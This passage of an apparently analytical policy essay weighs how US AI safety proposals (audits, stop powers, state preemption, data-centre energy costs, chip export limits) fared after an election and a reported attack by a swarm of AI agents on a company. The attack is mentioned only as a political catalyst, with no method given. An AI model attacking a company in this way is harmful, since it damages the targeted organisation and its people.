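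| Independent audits | Absent from California's SB 53; promised in the White House accord; required by the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill | Advocates kept the idea alive, and the attack may have helped |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Appears in several bills, none of them passed | The attack gave sponsors an example |
| States' freedom to set stricter rules | Partly traded away in the FRONTIER Act; restored in an outline in November | The Democratic victory and pressure from campaigners |
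| Protection from data centres' energy costs | The Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on 9 November | Electricity bills |
| Limits on chip sales to China | House leaders of both parties supported adding them to a defence bill | Rivalry with China and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia |

The Senate voted on the energy bill six days after the election, when the House had still not voted on the FRONTIER Act. Voters had asked for cheaper electricity far more clearly than they had asked for audits. The energy bill would also change federal permitting, so its supporters included people who wanted to build faster. Chip limits advanced for reasons mostly unrelated to the safety campaign, though Public First supports them.

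Advocates deserve the most credit for having proposals ready. The safety provisions of the FRONTIER Act were in the draft its sponsors released in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack couldn't have inspired them. But it could make them easier to pass, as the Exxon Valdez spill did for oil-spill bills that had been stuck for years. The resulting oil-spill law took 17 months to pass, so the lack of an AI safety law by November doesn't show that the attack had no effect.

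Attention has also brought in blunter proposals. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to speed up AI research. Current coding models arguably meet it, so the ban's scope depends on how the criteria combine. Some safety advocates want a pause and would count the bill as progress. Those who want audits may find it harder to recruit Republicans if the best-known AI bill is a ban sponsored by Sanders. In the September CBS News poll, very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the country needed it to compete.

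### When advocates are likely to gain

Widening the fight helps safety advocates most when they want to block something. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, easily enough to stop a bill that overrides state AI laws. The public's dislike of the industry makes such a bill harder to support, and the states can keep passing laws in the meantime.

Widening the fight helps advocates much less when they need a new federal law. Even if every Democrat supported mandatory audits, advocates would need four Republican senators to end debate and eleven to override a veto. Angry voters could get them those Republican votes, as long as voters in both parties stay angry about the same thing. If AI becomes mainly a Democratic issue, the chance of a law could fall even as attention to AI keeps rising.

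Advocates also gain more from an incident that only their remedy addresses. A swarm of agents attacking a company makes people want models tested before release, but a higher electricity bill doesn't. Advocates can't choose which incident comes next, but they can decide what to say about it and whom to say it with. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, as Lau and colleagues report. It plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus has only just over two dozen members, but one of its leaders is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Safety advocates need other Republicans like him more than they need a larger majority among Democrats.
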